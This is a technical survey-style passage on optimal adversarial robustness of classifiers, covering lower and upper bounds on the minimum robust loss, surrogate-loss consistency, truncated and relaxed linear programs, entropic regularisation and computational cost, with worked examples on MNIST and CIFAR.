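Here x ranges over the inputs of class i, and φ_i is the program's optimal solution for that class. This is the softmax function, which most networks already use to turn scores into probabilities.

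García Trillos and García Trillos also rewrote the attacker's problem. In the barycentre problem for cross-entropy, they replaced the requirement that the distribution λ be at least as large as every altered class with a Kullback–Leibler term, which measures how one distribution differs from another.

### Why L* still gives a bound

For every q between 0 and 1, −ln q is at least 1 − q. A classifier's robust cross-entropy is therefore at least its robust loss, which is at least L*. In the triangle, this lower bound is 0.5 when the minimum robust cross-entropy is 0.693, and 0.667 when the minimum is 1.099.

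Jensen's inequality gives a better bound on cross-entropy in terms of L*. The average of −ln q is at least −ln of the average q, and no classifier's average q exceeds 1 − L*, so every classifier's robust cross-entropy is at least −ln(1 − L*). This bound is exact for the triangle in both cases. For the cat of weight 0.7 and the dog of weight 0.3, it is only 0.357, while the true minimum is 0.611, because the optimal q differs between the two examples.

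García Trillos and García Trillos connect the two losses through a family with a parameter α:

ℓ_α(q) = (1 − q^(1−α)) / (1 − α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1.

At α = 0 this is 1 − q, and it approaches −ln q as α approaches 1. Economists use the same functions, with the sign reversed, to describe how strongly someone dislikes inequality. A larger α penalises a classifier more for giving some examples a very low q. For two conflicting examples, the optimal q is proportional to p^(1/α). With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the cat's q therefore falls from 1 at α = 0 to 0.845 at α = 0.5 and 0.7 at α = 1.

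For the triangle, the lowest achievable losses are:

| α | Only pairs conflict | All three share a point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (error rate) | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.845 |
| 0.75 | 0.636 | 0.961 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0.693 | 1.099 |

The loss increases with α for every q below 1, so the optimum for a smaller α is a lower bound on the optimum for a larger α. This is useful when the program for α = 1 is hard to solve.

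### The 2025 experiments

García Trillos and García Trillos first drew 20 points from each of three Gaussian classes in the plane, with means at (−2, 2), (2, 2) and (−2, −2) and variance 1. For every α, the optimal loss rose with the ℓ2 budget until the attacker could merge all three classes, where it reached 2/3 for α = 0 (error rate) and ln 3 for α = 1 (cross-entropy). At a budget of 1, the optimal classifiers for these two losses differed by more than 0.1 only on points near the boundaries between classes. On those points, the cross-entropy classifier tended to give more probability to the point's own label. The solver converged much faster when it started from a slightly altered solution for a smaller α.

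They then took 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 and computed bounds for α = 0, 0.75 and 1. To keep the program small, they included only conflicts of at most two or at most three images. Including triples made little difference at small budgets but gave higher bounds at larger ones. With pairs alone, the cross-entropy bound cannot exceed ln 2, because q = 1/2 for every image satisfies all the constraints. Merging all four digits would give ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

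Under ℓ∞ the curves rose in steps, because many pairs of images are nearly the same ℓ∞ distance apart. At large ℓ∞ budgets the solver for α = 1 did not converge within its iteration limit, so those values are missing. The best q from an unfinished run cannot replace them, because its loss is above the minimum and therefore not a lower bound. The solution for α = 0.75 does give a lower bound. The experiment used only 200 images, so it shows that the method works on real data but not that it scales. Part of the method's advantage over L* would also disappear in a comparison with −ln(1 − L*) instead.

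### Attackers who maximise the wrong quantity

In adversarial training, the attacker usually tries to raise the cross-entropy and the defender tries to lower it. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that using cross-entropy as the attacker's objective weakens the attacker if the real aim is to cause errors.

Their argument concerns networks that output the label with the highest score. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two altered versions of an image. At the first, the network gives the true label 0.11, one other label 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. At the second, it gives the true label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 at the first and 0.71 at the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first, where the network is still right, over the second,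 where it is wrong.

The problem arises only with three or more classes. With two, the network errs exactly when the true label's probability drops below 1/2, so the point with the highest cross-entropy is an error whenever one exists. The problem also disappears for soft classifiers, whose chance of error is 1 − h(x̃)_y.

The remedy is to give the players different objectives. For each wrong label j, the attacker searches for the alteration that maximises the margin, which is the score of j minus the score of the true label. It then keeps the alteration with the largest margin over all j. A positive margin means that the network misclassifies the image. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the altered images, because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error (up to a constant factor) and is easy to minimise by gradient descent. The training game is therefore no longer zero-sum,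 but the game that defines L* is unchanged.

Robey and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Standard adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks and then declines as training continues. Under a 40-step attack, the accuracy of a network trained this way fell from 45.9% at its best checkpoint to 39.5% at the end. With the new attacker, BETA, it fell only from 45.2% to 45.0%. But the best checkpoints were about equally robust, so BETA offers little benefit to someone who stops training at the right time.

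When used to test nine leading models, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, with 30 steps instead of AutoAttack's four attacks of 100 steps each. An existing targeted attack with the same number of steps as BETA did at least as well as BETA on all nine. If any alteration causes an error, the theory guarantees that one with the largest possible margin does, but no gradient method is sure to find it for a deep network.

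Using a surrogate loss for both the attacker and the classifier can still guarantee some robustness, although Robey and colleagues conclude that it removes any guarantee. Wherever a network mislabels an altered image, the true label's probability is at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2. The robust error is therefore at most the worst-case cross-entropy divided by ln 2, and a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.07 would guarantee an error of about 10% or less. The guarantee requires the true worst case, which the attacks used in training only approximate, and it is uninformative once the cross-entropy exceeds ln 2.

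Bhagoji and colleagues had also found that trained networks don't reach the lowest achievable cross-entropy, though they come closer to it than to L*. The choice of surrogate therefore can't explain the whole gap to L*.

### Does minimising a surrogate reach L*?

Even with a perfect attacker, a defender that minimises cross-entropy might have a poor error rate. A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every sequence of classifiers whose surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the error rate also approaches its minimum. For two labels, a classifier usually computes a score f(x) and answers +1 when the score is positive. Its surrogate loss is φ(f(x)) for the label +1 and φ(−f(x)) for the label −1. Cross-entropy corresponds to φ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)), which is convex. Without an attacker, a convex φ is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at 0.

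Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex surrogate is consistent under attack. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* gives a short version of their counterexample. Both labels have the same uniform distribution on a ball, and the attacker can move any input to any other point of the ball. The best classifier gives one label everywhere, so L* = 1/2. Let the score be 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. As n grows, the robust cross-entropy approaches its minimum of ln 2. But the attacker can always move an example to a point where the score has the wrong sign, so the robust error is 1 for every n.

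The failure comes from rounding. At n = 100, the classifier's probabilities are all within 0.003 of 1/2, and its robust loss as a soft classifier is about 0.502, which is almost optimal. Rounding these probabilities to hard labels lets the attacker cause an error on every example.

A consistent surrogate has to discourage such near-ties. Frank and Niles-Weed proved in the same paper that a surrogate is consistent for all two-label distributions exactly when some t satisfies

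½φ(t) + ½φ(−t) < φ(0),

apart from mild conditions on φ. When the labels are equally likely, a clear score then costs less than a score of 0. No convex function can satisfy this. One that does is the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative scores, falls in a straight line to 0 at a score of ρ, and stays there. At t = ρ the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1. The shifted sigmoid loss also qualifies, as Meunier and colleagues had conjectured. They had shown only that it is calibrated, meaning that it passes a test applied at one input at a time. Without an attacker, this test is equivalent to consistency. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) recounts that under attack it is necessary but not sufficient, including for restricted families of classifiers.

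How much the counterexample matters depends on the data. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) proved that for data with a probability density, the usual convex surrogates are consistent exactly when the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. Two optimal regions count as the same if every region between their intersection and their union is also optimal. For two Gaussian classes on a line with equal variances, the optimum is unique as long as the budget is less than half the distance between the means. Beyond that, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal but don't count as the same. For Gaussians with the same mean and different variances, the optimum is unique at every budget. But Frank cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive budget, and no general test for uniqueness exists in more than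 one dimension.

When L* = 0, cross-entropy is consistent without any density assumption because, as explained above, each error has a loss of at least ln 2. L* is 0 for CIFAR-10 at common perturbation budgets, so driving the worst-case cross-entropy to 0 there would also drive the robust error to 0. The known inconsistency of convex losses therefore does not explain why networks fail on those images.

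Consistency guarantees only that the robust error approaches L* as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) bounds how far the robust error can be above L* for a given excess surrogate loss. For consistent surrogates such as the ρ-margin loss, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss. Convex losses have a similar bound if an optimal attack leaves every label probability at least some fixed distance from 1/2. The constant grows as that distance shrinks. In the corresponding bound without an attacker, the constant for cross-entropy is about 12 when the label probabilities stay at least 0.2 from 1/2, so an excess cross-entropy of 0.01 allows an excess error of up to 0.12. Whether the robust bounds are the best possible is an open question.

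*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out that, even when a surrogate loss is consistent, one classifier can have a lower surrogate loss than another but a higher error rate. It also cites a 2012 result that, within a restricted family of classifiers, the one with the lowest convex surrogate loss can have an error rate close to 1 while another's is close to 0. Most of the consistency theorems above concern minimisation over all measurable functions, as in the definition of L*, so they do not rule this out for networks of a given architecture.

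## Relaxed games and the direction in which each errs

The linear program for L* has one inequality per conflict, and the number of possible conflicts grows very quickly with the number of classes. For ten classes with 100 examples each, *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (Penka, 2024) counts more than 10²⁰ possible groups of examples. Researchers therefore solve easier versions of the game, called relaxations, and prove whether the answer is a lower or upper bound on L*.

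A change that helps the classifier, such as giving it extra information or restricting the attacker, can only lower the value of the game, so the new value is a lower bound on L*. Restricting the classifier can only raise the value, which gives an upper bound.

Judging a trained network requires both kinds. Suppose a network has a robust loss of 0.5 and a relaxation shows that L* is at least 0.1. The network might still be optimal, because L* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. An upper bound of 0.2 on L* would prove that the network's loss is at least 0.3 above the optimum.

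### Truncation: a list of candidate labels

Truncation at level m keeps the conflicts of at most m examples and ignores all larger ones. The program becomes

1 − L*(m) = max Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and, for every conflict of at most m examples, Σ q_v ≤ 1 over its members.

Dropping inequalities allows more choices of q, so the maximum cannot decrease and L*(m) is at most L*. Raising m restores inequalities, so L*(m) never decreases as m goes from 1 to K, the number of classes. It starts at L*(1) = 0 and ends at L*(K) = L*.

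Dai and colleagues prove that L*(m) is also the exact value of a slightly different game. The attacker alters the input as before, but must also give the classifier a list of m labels that includes the true one. The attacker may choose the list based on the example.

The proof applies the earlier rule for turning q into a classifier, but only to the labels on the list. The examples that set these labels' probabilities form a conflict of at most m members, which the truncated program includes, so the probabilities sum to at most 1. Conversely, the attacker can move all members of such a conflict to their shared point and give the same list for each, which forces the classifier to divide its probability among their labels. The attacker gains nothing by merging more than m labels, because the classifier can rule out any label that isn't on the list.

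In the triangle of cat, dog and fox, suppose all three share a point and m = 2. The attacker moves the cat to the centre and gives the list "cat, dog". The classifier can rule out the fox and give each remaining label probability 1/2. Its loss is 1/2, whereas without the list it would be 2/3.

Truncation also means that L*(m) cannot exceed 1 − 1/m, because setting every q to 1/m satisfies all the remaining inequalities. This limit is 1/2 with pairs alone and 2/3 with triples. For ten equally common classes, L* rises to 0.9 once the attacker can merge them all, so both truncated bounds then fall far short of it.

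### How much truncation can lose

In their 2024 paper, García Trillos and colleagues bound this shortfall. Take an optimal cover for the full program that covers every example exactly, and let Z_k be the sum of its multipliers on conflicts of exactly k examples. Then

L* − L*(m) ≤ Σ over k > m of (k/m − 1) Z_k.

The proof replaces each large conflict with smaller ones inside it:

1. Take a conflict e of k > m examples with multiplier z_e. Every subset of m of its examples is also a conflict, because the subset still shares the point that e shares.
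2. Set z_e to 0 and add z_e / (k−1 choose m−1) to the multiplier of each of these subsets.
3. Each example in e belongs to (k−1 choose m−1) of the subsets, so its coverage does not change.
4. There are (k choose m) subsets, and (k choose m) / (k−1 choose m−1) = k/m. The multipliers that replace z_e therefore add up to (k/m) z_e, an increase of (k/m − 1) z_e.

Doing this for every large conflict gives a cover that uses only conflicts of at most m examples. Its total is 1 − L* plus the sum in the bound. The best truncated cover has a total of 1 − L*(m), which cannot be higher, so L* − L*(m) is at most that sum.

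When all three examples in the triangle share a point, the exact cover puts 1/3 on the triple, so Z₃ and the total are both 1/3. At m = 2, the proof replaces the triple with three pairs of 1/6 each, for a total of 1/2. This is the optimal cover when only pairs count. The truncation error is therefore 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which equals the bound of (3/2 − 1) × 1/3.

A dataset can have several optimal covers, and some give a better bound on the truncation error than others. For example, with weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, L* is 0.4 with or without the triple conflict, so truncation causes no error. One optimal cover puts 0.15 on the triple, 0.10 on the pair of heavier examples and 0.35 on the heaviest example alone, which gives a bound of 0.075. Another uses only pairs and the heaviest example alone, and gives the exact bound of 0.

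The total error is also at most 1/m − 1/K for every dataset. In an exact cover, a conflict of k examples accounts for k times its multiplier in weight, so the sum of k Z_k over all k is 1. The bound follows because (k/m − 1) Z_k = (1/m − 1/k) k Z_k and k is at most K. For ten classes, the limit is 0.4 with pairs and about 0.23 with triples. The error reaches this limit when the classes are equally common and the attacker can merge all of them.

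A tighter figure requires Z_k, which comes from the full program that truncation is meant to avoid. The theorem therefore shows that truncation is harmless when some optimal attack makes little use of large conflicts, but it can't by itself show that a particular truncated value is accurate. A direct test is to sum the truncated solution q over each larger conflict. If no sum exceeds 1, some real classifier achieves q and L*(m) = L*.

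### Six points and a growing budget

A larger budget creates more three-way conflicts, but the best attack does not always rely on them more. García Trillos and colleagues show this with an example of six equally weighted points from three classes. Three of the points, one from each class, form a triangle with side 1. Each of these three also has a partner from another class, 2.0207 away on the outside of the triangle.

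As the ℓ2 budget grows, the attacker can first merge pairs within the triangle, then all three of its corners, and finally each corner with its partner:

| Budget ε | L* | L*(2) | Multiplier on the triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.577 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.577 to 1.010 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| just above 1.010 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Between 0.577 and 1.010, the attacker merges the three corners and leaves their partners alone. Above 1.010, the conflicts are the same as in the earlier dataset of six examples, where the attacker does better by pairing each corner with its partner. This pairing is the only optimal cover, because each partner conflicts only with its own corner.

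As the budget grows, the truncation error therefore rises from 0 to 1/12 and then drops back to 0, so a truncated value that is too low at one budget can be exact at a larger one. In the middle range, the error bound is (3/2 − 1) × 1/6 = 1/12, which again equals the true error.

García Trillos and colleagues saw similar fluctuations when they solved the program for three small datasets: a synthetic one with 30 points from each of six Gaussian classes, Fisher's measurements of 150 irises from three species, and a set of 214 glass samples of six types. The share of the optimal plan's weight in conflicts of a given size did not simply rise or fall with the budget.

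### Searching for useful conflicts

Penka searches for the conflicts that matter instead of excluding all large ones. Any selection of conflicts that includes the single examples gives a valid lower bound, because leaving out the others only takes options away from the attacker. For any number of classes, the full program has an optimal cover that uses at most N conflicts, where N is the number of examples, so a small selection could be enough to reach L* exactly.

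The search adapts genetic column generation, a method for large transport problems:

1. Start with the single examples, which corresponds to no attack.
2. Solve the program using only the conflicts found so far.
3. Pick a conflict that the solution uses, and either add an example from a new class or swap one of its members for another example.
4. If the resulting examples share a point, add them to the list as a new conflict.
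5. After a set number of attempts, return to step 2.

The bound never falls between rounds, since the list only grows. But the search may stall below L*, because it tries only conflicts one change away from those in use. A new conflict can improve the bound only if the current q sums to more than 1 over its members. If no conflict has such a sum, the bound is exact, but a random search can't confirm this without checking every conflict.

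Penka uses this test to filter candidates in a second game, in which the attacker has no fixed limit on how far it can move each example but is penalized for the squared distance. The attacker can then merge any group of examples at some penalty, so feasibility no longer rules out any group. The algorithm accepts a group only if its q values sum to more than 1 plus the penalty for merging it, and it discards unused groups once the list exceeds 3N. The result is a lower bound on the value of the second game. It does not bound L* at a fixed ε, because the plan may move some examples farther than ε.

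Penka tried both methods on ten synthetic Gaussian classes and on 30 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Both datasets have many overlapping classes, so truncation would considerably underestimate L*.

### Choosing a pair of classes in advance

Using only two-class problems gives a lower bound that takes less computation. K classes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten classes, and the fast algorithms for two classes can solve each pair separately. Let a_ij be the optimal robust loss on the examples of classes i and j alone. Dai and colleagues combine the values a_ij by changing the order of events in the game with a list.

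The attacker now learns the true class, names a second class, and only then sees the example and alters it. The classifier receives the altered input and the names of both classes. Let P_i be the weight of class i, and let s_ij be the probability that the attacker names class j when the true class is i. The value of this game is

L_co = max Σ P_i a_ij s_ij, summed over all i and j, subject to s_ij ≥ 0, s_ij = s_ji and Σ over j of s_ij = 1 for every i.

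Under the symmetry condition s_ij = s_ji, the choice of pair gives the classifier no information beyond the fact that the true label is one of the two. If the pair is "cat, dog", the two labels keep the relative frequencies they have in the data, so the classifier's best strategy is to use the optimal classifier for those two classes.

When all classes are equally common, this is a maximum-weight coupling. The attacker matches each class with a partner to maximize the total loss, which is a standard assignment problem. The solution may not be symmetric, but averaging it with its transpose makes it symmetric without changing the total loss.

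L_co cannot exceed L*(2), because the attacker has to choose the pair of classes before seeing the example. Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and fox, each with two equally weighted examples. One cat conflicts with one dog, the other cat with one fox, and the other dog with the other fox. An attacker who sees the example first can always name the class it conflicts with, so L*(2) = L* = 1/2. But for any two classes, only one pair of examples conflicts, so each a_ij is 1/4 and L_co is also 1/4, half of L*.

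The coupling also limits how often the attacker can use the most easily confused classes. For MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found that the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 had much higher optimal losses than any others. The attacker can name 4 or 7 alongside a 9, but the probabilities of these two choices can't add up to more than 1, so it can't take full advantage of both pairs. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, bird–deer had the highest loss, followed by bird–frog and deer–frog.

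### An upper bound from random rounding

Any classifier with a known robust loss gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable loss. For any set of examples with no conflicts between them, some hard classifier labels every example in the set correctly under attack, so its loss is at most the total weight of the remaining examples. Finding the heaviest such set is NP-hard, but a random procedure finds a conflict-free set whose average weight has a guaranteed lower bound.

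The procedure starts from any non-negative numbers w_v, one for each example v. It repeatedly draws examples at random, with probabilities proportional to w_v, and keeps an example if it comes up before every example that conflicts with it. Only one of two conflicting examples can come up before the other, so the kept examples never conflict. Only draws of v or its neighbours in the conflict graph affect whether v is kept, so the chance of keeping v is w_v divided by the sum of w over v and its neighbours.

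Multiplying these chances by the weights p_v gives the average weight of the kept set. At least one set must be as heavy as the average, so

L* ≤ L_hard ≤ L_CW = 1 − Σ p_v w_v / (w_v + Σ over neighbours u of w_u),

where L_hard is the lowest robust loss of any hard classifier and the outer sum omits examples with w_v = 0. Dai and colleagues derived this bound by generalising the Caro–Wei theorem. In the original theorem, every w_v is 1, and a graph whose vertices have d_v neighbours contains a conflict-free set of at least Σ 1/(d_v + 1) vertices.

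L_CW depends on the choice of w. Suppose a dog conflicts with both a cat and a fox, the cat and the fox do not conflict, and all three have equal weight. Setting every w to 1 gives the cat and the fox a chance of 1/2 each and the dog a chance of 1/3, so L_CW = 5/9. Setting w to 1 for the cat and the fox and 0 for the dog gives L_CW = 1/3, which equals L*.

Dai and colleagues therefore set w to q, the solution of the truncated program with m = 2. If every entry of q is 0 or 1, the examples with q = 1 do not conflict, and the procedure keeps exactly those. L_CW then equals L*(2), and both bounds are exact because L* lies between them. If some entries are fractional, the two bounds can differ.

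### Where bounds from pairs stop

The various bounds fall in a fixed order:

L_co ≤ L*(2) ≤ L*(3) ≤ … ≤ L* ≤ L_hard ≤ L_CW.

For the triangle with equal weights, their values are:

| | Only pairs conflict | All three share a point |
|---|---|---|
| L_co | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L*(2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L* | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| L_hard | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| L_CW | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The truncated program sets every q to 1/2. Each example then has a chance of (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3 in the random procedure, which gives L_CW = 2/3. The bounds are 1/2 and 2/3 in both cases, but the true value is 1/2 in one and 2/3 in the other.

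Better rounding can't narrow this range. The two triangles have the same weights and the same conflicting pairs, so any method that uses only this information must give the same answer for both. Telling them apart requires checking whether the three neighbourhoods share a point. If they do, L*(3) rises to 2/3, which equals the upper bound. If they don't, L* is 1/2, but L_CW stays at 2/3 because no hard classifier does better.

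Dai and colleagues point to another possible upper bound, which does not restrict the classifier to hard labels. It treats every set of examples that conflict pairwise as if they shared a point, and requires their q values to add up to at most 1. These extra inequalities can only lower the achievable accuracy, so the resulting loss is at least L*. It is also at most L_hard, because a hard classifier can protect only one example in such a set. For the earlier pentagon, this bound equals L*, while L_hard is higher. Under ℓ∞ it is exact for every dataset, because boxes that overlap in pairs always share a point. The drawback is that the number of such sets can be enormous.

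### Entropic regularisation

The remaining approach keeps the attacker's program but makes it easier to solve approximately. Entropic regularisation rewards the attacker for spreading weight over many conflicts. For a fixed budget, the program becomes

minimise Σ z_e − ηH(z), where H(z) = Σ z_e (1 − ln z_e),

subject to covering every example exactly. The sums run over all conflicts of at most m examples, and η > 0 sets the strength of the reward. H is the entropy, which is higher when the multipliers z_e are more evenly spread.

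The solution has a simple form, with one number g_v for each example:

z_e = exp((Σ over v in e of g_v − 1) / η).

García Trillos and colleagues find these numbers with a version of the Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard method in optimal transport. It starts with every g_v at 0. In each step it compares the coverage of each example, the sum of z_e over the conflicts containing it, with the example's weight p_v. It then picks the class with the largest mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and updates every example v in that class:

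new g_v = old g_v + η ln(p_v / coverage of v).

For each example v in a class, the update multiplies z_e by p_v divided by the coverage of v, for every conflict e that contains v. A conflict contains at most one example from each class, so these corrections don't interfere, and the whole class has exactly the right coverage after the update. The update may change the coverage of other classes, so the algorithm repeats the step until the total mismatch is below a chosen tolerance.

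If the algorithm runs until the mismatch disappears, the multipliers form an exact cover and therefore a valid attacker plan. This plan usually isn't the best one, because the attacker has traded some loss for entropy, so 1 − Σ z_e is a lower bound on L*(m) and on L*. For a conflicting cat and dog of equal weight, L* is 0.5, and the bound is 0.299 at η = 0.5, 0.495 at η = 0.1 and 0.49997 at η = 0.05.

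The bound must leave out the entropy term. At η = 0.1, the full regularised objective is about 0.414 for the cat and dog, and subtracting it from 1 would give 0.586, which is above L*.

Reducing η tightens the bound but slows convergence and can cause numerical instability. García Trillos and colleagues set η to δ/(4m ln(Kn)), for K classes of n examples each, to guarantee an error of at most δ relative to the truncated optimum. With ten classes of 100 examples each, m = 2 and δ = 0.05, this gives η ≈ 0.0009. They report instability when η is below about 0.01 and usually set it near that value, so their practical runs rely more on observed accuracy than on the guarantee.

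### Rounding to a valid plan

The algorithm usually stops while some mismatch remains, so its output may not be a plan. The fully converged solution gives a lower bound on the optimal loss, but an unfinished run may not, although García Trillos and colleagues state in their 2022 paper that the multimarginal Sinkhorn algorithm always does. For the cat and dog at η = 0.1, all three multipliers are about 0.00005 before the first update, so 1 − Σ z_e is 0.9999, almost twice L*. The value is too high because the multipliers leave most of the weight uncovered and the formula counts that weight as a success for the attacker.

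*On the Complexity of Approximating Multimarginal Optimal Transport* (2019) gives a rounding step that solves this problem for standard multimarginal transport. The 2024 paper by García Trillos and colleagues adapts it to conflicts of different sizes:

1. Go through the classes in turn. Whenever an example has more coverage than its weight, scale down all the conflicts that contain it until the two are equal.
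2. For every example with too little coverage, add the missing amount to the multiplier of that example alone.

Step 1 never increases any coverage, so a later correction can't undo an earlier one. Step 2 leaves the missing weight where it was, which the attacker is always allowed to do. The result covers every example exactly, so it is a feasible plan, and 1 − Σ z_e is a valid lower bound no matter how early the algorithm stops. For the cat and dog, the rounded bound is almost 0 before the first update, 0.25 after one update and about 0.33 after two.

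García Trillos and colleagues prove that rounding changes the multipliers by at most m times the total mismatch. With triples (m = 3) and a mismatch of 0.001, the total can shift by no more than 0.003. This supports their remark that skipping rounding has almost no effect if only the value of the bound is needed. The unrounded number is a close approximation, but it could lie slightly above L*, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on every classifier's robust loss.

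Their full algorithm also mixes a little uniform weight into each class before it starts, because examples with very small weights make the updates unstable. This changes nothing if all examples in a class have equal weight, as in an ordinary image dataset. If the weights differ, the rounding has to use the original weights, or the bound will apply to a slightly different dataset.

The numbers g_v also approximate the robustly correct probabilities q of an optimal classifier. In a converged solution every z_e is below 1, so the formula for z_e implies that the g values in each conflict add up to less than 1. If the program includes conflicts of every size, replacing any negative g_v with 0 therefore gives an achievable q and an upper bound on L*. For the cat and dog at η = 0.1, both g values are about 0.465, so L* is between 0.495 and 0.535. After truncation this upper bound can fail, because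 the g values in the larger conflicts that the program left out can add up to more than 1.

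## Computing cost and tightness, in theory and as measured

Computing L*, or a truncated version of it, requires finding the conflicts, storing them and solving the linear program. Any of these steps can become the bottleneck, depending on the budget and the number of classes.

### How many conflicts there can be

A conflict contains at most one example from each class. With K classes of n examples, each class can contribute any of its n examples or none, so there are (n + 1)^K − 1 possible conflicts. García Trillos and colleagues use the larger count (2^K − 1)n^K, which counts n^K groups for each of the 2^K − 1 non-empty sets of classes. For ten classes of 100 examples, the two counts are about 10²⁰ and 10²³.

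Truncation at level m reduces the growth from n^K to n^m. García Trillos and colleagues give (2^m − 1)n^m as the most conflicts that can remain, but this leaves out the choice of classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so with 100 examples each there are up to 451,000 conflicts of at most two examples, not 30,000. The correct maximum is the sum of (K choose k)n^k for k from 1 to m. For ten classes it gives:

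| Largest conflict counted | 100 examples per class | 5,000 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 examples | 4.5 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 3 examples | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| 4 examples | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 examples | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 9.8 × 10³⁶ |

The last column matches the CIFAR-10 training set. Storing every possible triple there, at 12 bytes each, would take about 180 terabytes.

The attacker can merge only a tiny fraction of these groups at moderate budgets. On the CIFAR-10 training set with an ℓ2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million triples and 10 million quadruples, or roughly one in 5 million possible triples and one in 13 billion possible quadruples. A list of that size fits easily in memory, and it can be shortened because the inequality for a quadruple implies those for the triples and pairs inside it.

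### Testing whether examples conflict

Every subset of a conflict is also a conflict, so a search can build large conflicts from small ones. García Trillos and colleagues join two conflicts of k − 1 examples that share k − 2 members, then test the resulting group of k. Penka's exhaustive search adds one example from a new class to each conflict already found. Both methods avoid testing most of the groups that cannot conflict, but if the budget is so large that most groups conflict, they save little computation compared with testing every group.

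Under ℓ2, the test is whether the group's smallest enclosing ball has a radius of at most ε. Dai and colleagues derive their formula for the radius from the matrix D of squared distances as follows:

1. Write the centre of the sphere through all the examples as a weighted average of them, with weights α that add up to 1.
2. The squared distance from this centre to example i is (Dα)ᵢ − ½αᵀDα. The centre is equally far from every example, so all entries of Dα equal the same number c.
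3. Hence α = cD⁻¹1. Because the weights add up to 1, c = 1/(1ᵀD⁻¹1).
4. Since αᵀDα = c, the squared radius is r² = c − c/2 = 1/(2 · 1ᵀD⁻¹1).

In the triangle with side 1, where r = 0.577, each corner has a weight of 1/3.

The sphere through all the examples gives the smallest enclosing ball only if no weight is negative, that is, if its centre lies in the examples' convex hull. In a triangle with sides 1, 1 and 1.8, the formula gives r = 1.147, but the weight at the obtuse corner is −1.63. The smallest enclosing disc has radius 0.9, half the longest side.

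When some weights are negative, Dai and colleagues drop those examples and use the sphere through the rest. This is correct for three examples but can fail for four, such as (−1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0) and (0.8, −0.5, 0.5). The last two have negative weights, so the rule keeps the first two and returns a radius of 1. The fourth point lies outside that ball, and the smallest ball containing all four has a radius of about 1.005. A budget between these two radii would produce a false conflict, which could push the computed bound above L*. Testing all the triples first prevents the error. If any weight is negative, a smaller subset determines the ball, so the four examples conflict exactly when all their triples do.

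This method uses the pixel values only once, to compute the distances. Penka instead used a general routine for smallest enclosing balls. Penka's search found no more conflicts among the CIFAR-100 images than among synthetic points in the plane, but took longer because each image has 3,072 pixel values.

The formula also shows how quickly large conflicts can follow small ones as the budget grows. If k examples all lie at distance 1 from each other, the attacker needs a budget of r = √((k − 1)/(2k)) to merge them. That is 0.5 for two examples, 0.577 for three, 0.612 for four and 0.671 for ten, so merging ten takes a budget only 34% larger than merging two. Distances in real data vary more, but García Trillos and colleagues also saw the number of large conflicts jump at sharp thresholds in their synthetic, iris and glass datasets.

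### Boxes under ℓ∞

Under ℓ∞ the test is much simpler. A group of examples conflicts exactly when its highest and lowest values differ by at most 2ε at every pixel. The neighbourhoods are boxes, and if every pair of boxes overlaps, all of them share a point, so the conflicting pairs determine every larger conflict.

Under ℓ∞, any three examples that conflict in pairs also conflict jointly. This makes larger conflicts easier to find but truncation less accurate, because the exact program has an inequality for each such triple that truncation at pairs omits. Under ℓ2, some of these triples have no joint conflict, so the exact program has no inequality for them. If an ℓ2 attack and an ℓ∞ attack produce the same conflicting pairs, L*(2) is the same for both, but L* is at least as high under ℓ∞, so the truncation error is at least as large.

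Checking pairs can also establish that truncation is exact. If no three examples all conflict pairwise, there are no conflicts among three or more examples, so L*(2) = L* in any norm.

### What is NP-hard

Finding the best hard classifier, or the heaviest conflict-free set of examples, is already NP-hard with three classes. Replacing each edge of a graph with a path through two new vertices increases the size of the largest conflict-free set by exactly one per original edge. The new graph needs only three labels, one for the old vertices and two for the new ones on each path. Points in enough dimensions can have any pattern of conflicting pairs, so an efficient method for three classes would also give an efficient way to find the largest conflict-free set in any graph.

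L* is easier to compute, because for a fixed number of classes the number of possible conflicts is polynomial in n, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. However, the degree of the polynomial grows with the number of classes.

Multimarginal optimal transport in general has the same problem. For k distributions on n points each, methods that work for any cost take time that grows like n^k. *Hardness results for Multimarginal Optimal Transport problems* (Altschuler and Boix-Adserà, 2020) puts their practical limit at around n = k = 10. But many costs have a short description, and some of these allow much faster algorithms.

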